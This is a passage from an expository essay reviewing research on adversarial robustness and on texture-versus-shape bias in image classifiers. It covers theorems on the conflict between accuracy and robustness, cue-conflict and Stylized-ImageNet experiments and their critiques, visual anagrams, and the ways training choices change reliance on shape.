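The spheres also suggest that a good record on random tests is poor evidence of safety against an attacker. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved this for another artificial task. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the classifier divides the space halfway between the balls' centres. Take centres 0.1 apart, points spread evenly through each ball, and 10,000 dimensions, which is far fewer than the 196,608 numbers in a 256-by-256 colour photograph. Their formulas then give these limits:

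- The classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million.
- A change of length 0.1 in the right direction can make it mislabel practically any point.
- A random change of up to the same length makes it mislabel at most about 3 points in 100,000.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Sutton and colleagues tested two networks trained on ImageNet. They fooled one, VGG19, with small calculated changes to 97% of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to ten times as large as the smallest calculated change that had worked. Only 1.4% of the images got a wrong label this way. For the other network, ResNet50, the figures were 94% and 2.5%.

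A developer who tested a superintelligent recogniser with random noise could therefore see no failures even if the system were easy to fool, and would have to search deliberately for the small changes that cause errors.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. In their example the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of one strong cue and many weak ones:

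- The strong cue equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak cues is a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. One weak cue is almost useless, because its mean shifts by 0.03 while its value typically varies by 1. The average of all 10,000 has the same shift but typically varies by only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong cue alone.

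An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can shift the mean of every weak cue from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak cues look exactly as if they came from the opposite class. The same change barely affects the strong cue, which is always +1 or −1. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the weak cues falls from over 99% to under 1%.

The theorem covers every classifier for this task, however clever. If its ordinary error rate is at most r, its robust accuracy is at most

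r × p / (1 − p).

When p is 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can then have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The bound holds because the attack makes an input with a correct strong cue look just like an ordinary input whose strong cue is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right by relying on the weak cues. It then relies on the weak cues for the attacked inputs too, where they are misleading.

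For tasks like this one, greater capability makes the conflict worse, because the most accurate classifier possible uses the weak cues fully and has almost no robust accuracy. But the theorem depends on the strong cue being imperfect. As p approaches 1, the bound rises until it no longer limits robust accuracy, and in an ordinary photograph of a panda the visible evidence is close to conclusive. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use brittle features that people ignore. The conflict would then affect the last few percentage points of accuracy, on tasks such as telling similar dog breeds apart, much more than it would affect telling pandas from gibbons.

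The theorem also assumes that the classifier must always choose a label. If it could decline to answer when the strong cue disagreed with the weak ones, it would decline on about 5% of ordinary inputs in the example above. The attacker could make it decline most of the time, but could get a wrong answer only when the strong cue was already wrong, which happens about 5% of the time.

### How large a robust network must be

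Christiano's expectation that robust labelling takes larger networks has some mathematical support. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure a network's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is small, a tiny change to an image cannot alter the output much.

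They considered a network with a given number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on n examples of d numbers each. If the labels contain some noise and the network fits the training examples more closely than that noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(n × d / parameters).

A network with as many parameters as training examples can fit those examples, but its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at least around √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55. Lowering the bound to about 1 requires d parameters for each example, or 3,072 times as many for CIFAR-10.

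The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry. In many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so any one smooth function is extremely unlikely to match n partly random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and d-dimensional inputs, the probability is roughly e to the power −nd/L². A network can match the labels only if it can represent an enormous number of functions, and that number grows roughly exponentially with the number of parameters. The network therefore needs at least about nd/L² parameters.

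Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a network would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters to be robust on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. Their estimate, which they called highly speculative, assumes that the images vary in far fewer dimensions than the 200,000 or so numbers that make up each one, perhaps a hundredth as many. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness by 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so they may have been too small.

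Under these assumptions, a network must be large to fit its training images smoothly. A large enough network can do so, but ordinary training may still produce a rough fit. Even a smooth fit doesn't guarantee correct labels for new images.

The number of parameters required also grows with the dataset. If each image counts for 2,000 dimensions, as in the ImageNet estimate, fitting CLIP's 400 million images in this way would take about 800 billion parameters. A system could avoid the requirement by not fitting the noise in its training data, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can have this effect. The requirement may also be too high for real photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the geometric assumption and gets a weaker bound, under which parameters in proportion to the number of examples may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026),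 later work has extended the law from squared error to the error measures developers commonly use for classification.

A superintelligent system would probably be very large, so the law removes one possible obstacle to its being robust. It doesn't predict that training would make the system robust.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each label. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs it confidently assigns to that class, usually with a probability above 0.9. To sample the "cat" manifold, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's probability for "cat" passes that threshold.

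They estimate the dimension of the set from how the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of variation, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the total number of directions if they all vary equally. For the accurate CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, it was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10. A second method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural photographs. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 against about 20, takes each figure from a different method, but the gap is very large with either method.

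CLIP gave a similar result, although it was trained differently. At its full input size, its manifolds had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. A caption of random letters produced a manifold as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and images sampled from both looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly all of image space and therefore comes close to every image. To illustrate this they model the manifold as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

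(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is how far the point sticks out beyond the ellipsoid in the remaining directions.

Take D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly from 6 to 30, as in their simulation, which makes R about 19.3.

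- For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second is zero because √(20/6) is only 1.8, so the total is about 509. Two random points have an expected squared distance of 512, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than any other point.
- For d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6, or 2. The second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, so the total is about 13.

The formula treats the ellipsoid as a round ball, which makes the second distance too small. Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. That is still a tenfold drop from the low-dimensional case, but it isn't small enough to explain invisible changes, since altering every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. The model supports the general trend, but showing that it holds for real networks requires measurements.

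They made those measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above the 10 of natural photographs. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise, but in the most robust networks a few classes with especially low dimension produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. None of the developers had set out to reduce the dimension, so the correlation was a test of the theory. It doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training pushes the boundaries of other classes away from each training image and could well lower the dimension as a side effect.

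The figure for natural cat photographs is not a fair substitute for a measurement of human perception, because such photographs are only a small part of what people would accept as a picture of a cat. People would also accept drawings, and any cat photograph with each pixel changed by an invisible amount. Since those pixels can change independently, the set of images people accept extends at least slightly in all 3,072 dimensions. That set is surely much thinner than the network's in most directions, but nobody has measured it.

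The sampling method adds to the difference. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, so if small adjustments are enough for a network to label noise a "cat", the samples will have nearly the full dimension of the noise they started from. The high figure then largely shows that the network's "cat" region lies close to any noise image. The CIFAR-10 network also had to assign one of ten labels, with no "none of these" option. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a match score of 0.6 between image and caption. Natural images typically score about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", so this definition of CLIP's "cat" manifold leaves out ordinary photographs of cats.

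These objections don't change the central observation that the network classifies certain noise images as cats with over 90% confidence, while a person would see only noise. Whether a superintelligent system would make the same mistake depends on its training. Although the number of pixels is fixed, training can change the set of images that a system accepts as cats, and adversarial training already shrinks it.

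### What the theorems leave open

None of these results proves that every possible system must be exploitable. The strongest such claim is a theorem by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, cited by Gilmer and colleagues. It describes an artificial dataset on which even a perfect classifier is vulnerable to certain changes. This can happen only when inputs from different classes lie close together, and nobody has shown that this is true of photographs of everyday objects.

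Ilyas and colleagues describe the opposite case, a simple task on which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds a different classifier that is just as accurate but easy to fool, while adversarial training finds the robust one. If real images resemble that task, a superintelligent system could avoid this blind spot, but only if somebody trained it, or it trained itself, to resist attacks.

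The theorems also model a recogniser as a fixed rule that gives one answer for each input, so they don't establish what happens when a system can check an image against other evidence.

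## Experiments that pit texture against shape

Many networks identify objects by surface pattern, while people go by outline. Researchers discovered this difference by making images in which the two cues conflict. Theorems about small changes don't explain it.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used such images to test the common assumption that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some earlier results had already cast doubt on this assumption, because the networks could recognise pictures whose shapes researchers had scrambled but did badly on sketches, which have outlines and no texture.

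### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region of the image, such as fur or elephant skin. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and chair. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly.

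Geirhos and colleagues then combined the pictures by style transfer. This method repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's responses to it have the same layout as those to the object photograph, say a cat, and the same overall statistics as those to the texture picture, say elephant skin. The result is a cue-conflict image, here a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all, but left the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category out of their analysis.

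In total, 97 people completed 48,560 trials across nine experiments. Only ten did the main cue-conflict experiment, but each saw all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The main text of the paper gives 0.3 seconds, but only 0.2 fits the stated length of a trial.) The noise limited the brain's further processing of the image, which made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and didn't mention shape or texture.

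When people named either the shape or the texture category, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

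The researchers told ten other people to ignore texture and name the shape, and this group gave almost the same answers as the first. They told another ten to ignore shape and name the texture, but these people still had a substantial bias towards shape. Networks that were much deeper, wider or smaller than the original four also favoured texture, as did a network trained on a different collection of photographs.

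### Training on images with useless textures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training images were responsible. If local patterns are enough to label ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network use anything else. They therefore made a new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. This largely preserved the shapes but stopped the textures from predicting the label.

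A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of stylised ones. After training on stylised images, a ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary ones. The share of shape answers in the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%.

A ResNet-50 modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on them, but only 10.0% on stylised images after training on those. Labelling the stylised images therefore required information from larger areas.

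The architecture stayed the same, so the preference for texture can't be a fixed property of convolutional networks. This counts against Kayyam's view that such networks rely on texture whatever their training data, at least as far as this test can measure that reliance.

The retrained network also handled most kinds of noise and changes in contrast better, though none of these had appeared in its training. It handled blur worse. But its first guess was right for only 60.2% of ordinary photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both collections and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

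It is less clear that greater use of shape caused the robustness. On a standard error score covering 15 kinds of image corruption, where lower is better, the ordinary network scored 76.7 and one trained on both collections scored 69.3. The network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary one. The variety of the training images may have mattered as much as the shift towards shape.

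### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise the result of a cue-conflict test as a single number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and names the shape in 40, the texture in 10 and something else in 50. Its shape bias is 40/50, or 80%, because the score leaves out the 50 images where it named neither. A network that named the shape in 4 images, the texture in 1 and something else in 95 would have the same score.

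The score can also rise without any improvement in recognising shape. If a network correctly identifies 40 shapes and 40 textures, its shape bias is 50%. If retraining makes it worse at recognising textures, so that it identifies only 10 of them but still 40 shapes, its shape bias rises to 80%. The jump to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, which was designed to make texture useless as a cue, may therefore reflect worse texture recognition rather than better shape recognition.

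### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, had three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues had made and used their images:

- Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the whole image gets more evidence for the texture category.
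- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

They also argued that when cues conflict, a network might follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it doesn't need that cue in ordinary images. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy fell. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, an object's overall arrangement. They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, the form of its small parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

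Twenty people took the same test. The images were shown as briefly as in 2018, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of names and could also answer "not clear". The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
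| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the unaltered photographs but only about 26% of the finely shuffled ones (27.6% of its original accuracy). People correctly labelled about 74% of the shuffled ones. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Better training greatly reduces this dependence on local shape, although some efficient modern networks still have it.

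Shuffling the squares leaves the texture inside each one intact, so a network that identified objects by texture alone should have lost little accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy, which is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the 2018 result.

The comparison between texture and shape is weaker, because the alterations were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information. A network might tolerate losing half the texture and still depend on the rest. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some pretrained networks may have done well because their training included similar alterations.

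People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the researchers shuffled the nine large squares, but this doesn't show that people ignore the overall arrangement of objects. With only 16 categories, a visible wheel or beak is often enough to identify the object. The method measures how much an observer needs a cue, so it can miss a cue that the observer uses but can do without. A network could well need local shape in ordinary photographs and still follow texture when the two conflict.

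Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50s trained for other purposes. Those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended much more on texture, which makes sense because a field or a residential area has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. Most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. These results suggest that the cues a recogniser uses depend a great deal on what it is trained to tell apart.

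### A replacement for the cue-conflict images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agreed that the 2018 images were flawed. They asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in samples of those images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The ten people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

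Kim and colleagues also objected to how the test counts answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test uses only its preferences among 16 categories. If the network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16, and its second is "cat", its answer may be counted as "cat". On average, convolutional networks named 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures under this rule, but only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when all 1,000 labels counted. The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain away the bias towards texture. Texture answers outnumbered shape answers by about five to one with all the labels, compared with three to two under the restricted rule.

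Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately, using 6,000 source images from 20 categories. For ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, they extracted white contours on a black background. For the other ten, which have distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

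The scoring uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. For N images,

sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N).

A correct label adds 1 to the sum if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this sum separately for shape and texture, so a network that is poor at both gets two low scores. They also divide each score by the total of the two to get a preference. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which means almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

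The two tests also gave different results for large models. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. Only one OpenCLIP model had a statistically significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, but all three did on the new images. The DINOv2 models had a preference for shape on both. The OpenCLIP results agree with Burgert and colleagues' finding that CLIP came closest to people, and suggest that the older test can miss a reliance on shape in models like CLIP.

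However, the new benchmark does not test what a network does when shape and texture conflict. It compares how well a network recognises hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognises cheetahs from their coats. The results also depend on the choice of categories, and became mixed when Kim and colleagues included less distinctive ones.

Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by testing whether it detected the effects they expected various training methods to have. It did so consistently, whereas the cue-conflict test and a measure based on Burgert and colleagues' method did not. But this validation is only as reliable as the expectations behind it. For example, Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to leave the preference between texture and shape unchanged, so they treated the large rise in shape bias on the cue-conflict images as a fault in the test.

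### How far the original test can be defended

Defenders of the cue-conflict test can partly answer the concern about the icons by pointing out that people favoured shape even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to name the texture. The preference therefore seems hard to override. But the same icons were on the screen in that experiment, so the result doesn't rule out their influence.

The objection about backgrounds is harder to answer. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control in which they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than in the original experiment. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports a similar test on 86 models. Masking the texture outside the object raised their shape bias substantially,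 and for ordinary networks the gain was about as large as from training on stylised images. Because the masking did not change the object's shape, the original percentages probably exaggerate how strongly networks prefer texture.

Part of the dispute with Burgert and colleagues is about words. The 2018 definition of texture allowed for small shapes within a pattern, as in the picture of many bottles. On that definition, a network that responds to an eye or a wheel wherever it appears is using something close to texture. Burgert and colleagues would call this local shape, but under either description the network relies on small-scale information.

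The best evidence for the original claim is that an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, whereas Burgert and colleagues' smoothing filter lowered its accuracy by only about a fifth. Some of the difference must come from the harder task, since Stylized-ImageNet has 1,000 labels to choose from and the filter test had 16 categories. But Stylized-ImageNet also replaces each image's texture with that of a painting, while the filter only weakens the texture already there. A network can apparently do fairly well with less texture and still make many errors when the texture is misleading.

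### Tests of whole-object shape

Visual anagrams directly measure whether a model can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of the experiments above does. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to show either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model can't identify the animal from the pieces alone.

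The researchers made the pictures with an image generator that starts from random noise and refines it in small steps. At each step, they calculated one correction that would make the image more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged image more like an elephant, and applied both. They produced 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

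A standard ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs solved 17, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size that learns from images and captions much as CLIP does, solved 56. The two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), so that benchmark would not have revealed that one was more than three times as good at recognising whole shapes. The best models approached the score of people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

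Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but did hardly any better on the anagrams. Analysis of one such ResNet-50 suggested that small, richly textured fragments often still determined its answers. Adversarial training also raised shape bias without improving anagram scores, which supports Kim and colleagues' doubts about the cue-conflict result. It seems that both methods mainly taught networks to give texture less weight and did much less to make them combine parts into a whole.

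Architecture still matters, at least partly. Convolutional networks limited to small patches solved at most four pairs, so a model needs some way to combine distant parts of an image. A DINOv2 model that solved 44 pairs scored much lower when patches in its middle layers could exchange information only with their nearest neighbours. Allowing only distant exchanges made little difference. But the transformer that solved 17 pairs could also exchange information across the whole image, so a suitable architecture was not enough without suitable training.

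Anagram scores also correlated more strongly with models' robustness to noise (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). But the set of anagrams is small and contains only painted animals, and the image generator determines which arrangements are possible.

### Separating an object from its background

Recognising a shape usually involves separating the object, or "figure", from the background, or "ground". *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether 25 vision transformers represent this distinction, and whether they base it on shape.

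The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to decide from a model's internal values whether each patch of a photograph belonged to the object or the background. They then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours and applied the same probe without retraining it. If the model had used texture to separate object from background, the probe should have failed.

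For most models the probe still worked well, and for several it lost no accuracy. Probes on untrained versions of the models did much worse, so the models had learned the distinction from their training. Models trained only to label objects lost more accuracy than the others, with one exception, and had the most trouble with plain colours.

In tests with artificial images, probes nearly always classified a region as the object if another region surrounded it, and usually did so if it bulged outwards. People use both cues too. The evidence that parallel edges mattered was weaker, and symmetry had no clear effect, though psychologists also dispute how much symmetry matters to people. Larger models did better on most of the tests.

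These results show that many modern models, including some trained in quite different ways, contain information about shape. They don't show that the models use it to name objects, because the probe reads the information directly. A model could separate a cat from its background and still identify it by its fur. The researchers also didn't compare the models directly with people.

### What remains of the texture claim

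Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training rely more than people do on small-scale patterns, and false textures easily mislead them. The evidence no longer supports the broader claim that convolutional networks in general are biased towards texture, because training can change the preference and its apparent strength depends heavily on the test.

It is less certain whether this causes many errors in ordinary photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet photographs differed by up to 66% depending on whether the picture contained the texture a network most strongly associated with the object. They also examined a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often confidently mislabel, and found that over 90% contained a texture that was not the dominant one for the true label.

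But their method identifies the texture in a photograph from the network's own output. They recorded the labels a network gave to pictures of pure textures, then assigned each photograph the texture that had produced the most similar labels. If a network mislabels a photograph as a honeycomb, this method will tend to assign it a honeycomb texture whatever the photograph shows. Ten graduate students checked some of the assignments by choosing among four textures for each photograph. The students agreed with the method over 90% of the time for "hairy" and "fluffy", but only 13% of the time for "cobwebbed", which is worse than guessing. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence that texture caused the errors.

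Training can easily change the preference for texture, which is a reason to doubt that this particular blind spot would last in a superintelligent system. But overcoming the preference on the usual test would not be enough to show that the blind spot was gone, since a network can reach a shape bias of 81% and still fail most of the anagrams.

It is also debatable whether a superintelligent system should answer the cue-conflict test as people do. An image of a cat's shape covered in elephant skin has no correct label, and a system that could report both cues would understand the image better than one that always answered "cat". Anagrams are a fairer test because each picture has a correct answer that anyone can see.

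## How scale and training have changed reliance on texture and shape

In 2018 a standard convolutional network relied on shape in about a fifth of its decisions on cue-conflict images, while people did so 96% of the time. Five years later a Google model reached 87% without training on stylised images. In between, developers made networks hundreds of times larger, collected thousands of times as many images, switched to transformers, added captions, and changed how they crop and distort training images. The greater reliance on shape would probably carry over to a superintelligent system automatically if it came from size or data, but might not if it came from particular training choices.

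### Cropping and distorting the training images

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first tested whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once with shape as the correct answer and once with texture. In one set, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter. These figures, introduced by the psychologist David Navon in the 1970s, allow a fair comparison because both cues are letters. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. The networks therefore had no built-in difficulty with shape, so something about ImageNet training had to be responsible for their texture bias.

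Networks relied on texture partly because of how their training photographs were cropped. To add variety, developers usually show a network a different random piece of each photograph every time, covering from 8% to all of the picture. A small piece of a cat photograph often shows fur but seldom the whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four network designs they tried. For ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

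They then distorted the training images at random by changing colours, blurring and adding noise, a practice known as augmentation. These distortions are closer to the varied light and focus that people experience than painted textures are. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The third and fourth columns give the share of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape or by texture.

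| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | Accuracy, ImageNet photographs | Accuracy, sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
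| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The score rose both because the network gave fewer texture answers and because its shape answers more than tripled. The network's size and the 1.3 million photographs it learned from stayed the same, so a big shift towards shape doesn't require a larger network or more photographs.

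SimCLR trains a network without labels to recognise that two distorted versions of a picture come from the same original. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training on labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained on labels with SimCLR's distortions, the score was 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage probably comes from the distortions rather than the training objective. Other label-free objectives scored both above and below ordinary training. Learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated gave 32.3%, while another method that matches altered copies of a picture gave only 14.4%.

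Architecture also had modest effects. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation transformers use to exchange information between parts of an image, changed shape bias little (20.2% against 23.2%), although each position in this network could exchange information only with its neighbours. Hermann and colleagues also tested three networks that other researchers had designed to resemble the primate visual system. The one that best matched measurements of brains and behaviour had a shape bias of just 20.3%.

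Networks that classify images by texture still encode a good deal of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the shape category from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. These classifiers were right for 66.2% of cue-conflict images, compared with about 6% for guessing, while the network's own answer matched the shape for only 16.3%. The classifiers, unlike the network, were trained on cue-conflict images, so the gap overstates how much shape information the network leaves unused. Even so, much of the texture bias seems to arise late, when the network converts its features into an answer, and that should be easier to correct than an inability to detect shape.

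### More images, captions and transformers

Hermann and colleagues worked with ImageNet throughout. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models whose training sets ranged from about a million images to nearly a billion. They tested the models on 17 collections of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, rotated pictures and pictures with noise or low contrast. In a laboratory, 90 people made 85,120 judgements of the same kinds of image, seeing each one for a fifth of a second, as in the 2018 study.

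The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million images did much better on the altered pictures than those trained on ImageNet. They also did better than a small vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, although transformers had some advantage when the amount of data was equal. The best transformer, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average across the 17 collections, though people would probably have done better with more time to look at the pictures.

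No model matched people's shape bias, though several kinds came closer than standard convolutional networks. Vision transformers relied on shape more than most of those networks did. The clearest pattern was in adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 trained with different amounts of it, and shape bias rose with every increase. These networks were ordinary in size and learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so adversarial training is another way to raise shape bias without scale.

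CLIP came close to people on most measures, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data didn't fully explain it, because Noisy Student, a very accurate model trained on 300 million images, made errors that were much less like people's than CLIP's were. CLIP might also have had better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's are wrong. To test this, they had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but it was no more robust than usual. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method of matching images with captions did surprisingly poorly on altered images. Caption matching seems to have helped only in combination with a transformer, in which case no single change explains CLIP's similarity to people.

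### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

A model can go by shape and still fail on different pictures from people. Error consistency measures this directly. Suppose a person labels a share p of the images correctly and a model a share q. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

The score compares this with how often they actually agree in this sense:

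error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If both are 95% accurate, the expected agreement is 90.5%. If they never fail on the same image, they agree on 90% of images and the score is about −0.05. If half of each one's errors are on images the other also gets wrong, they agree on 95% and the score is 0.47.

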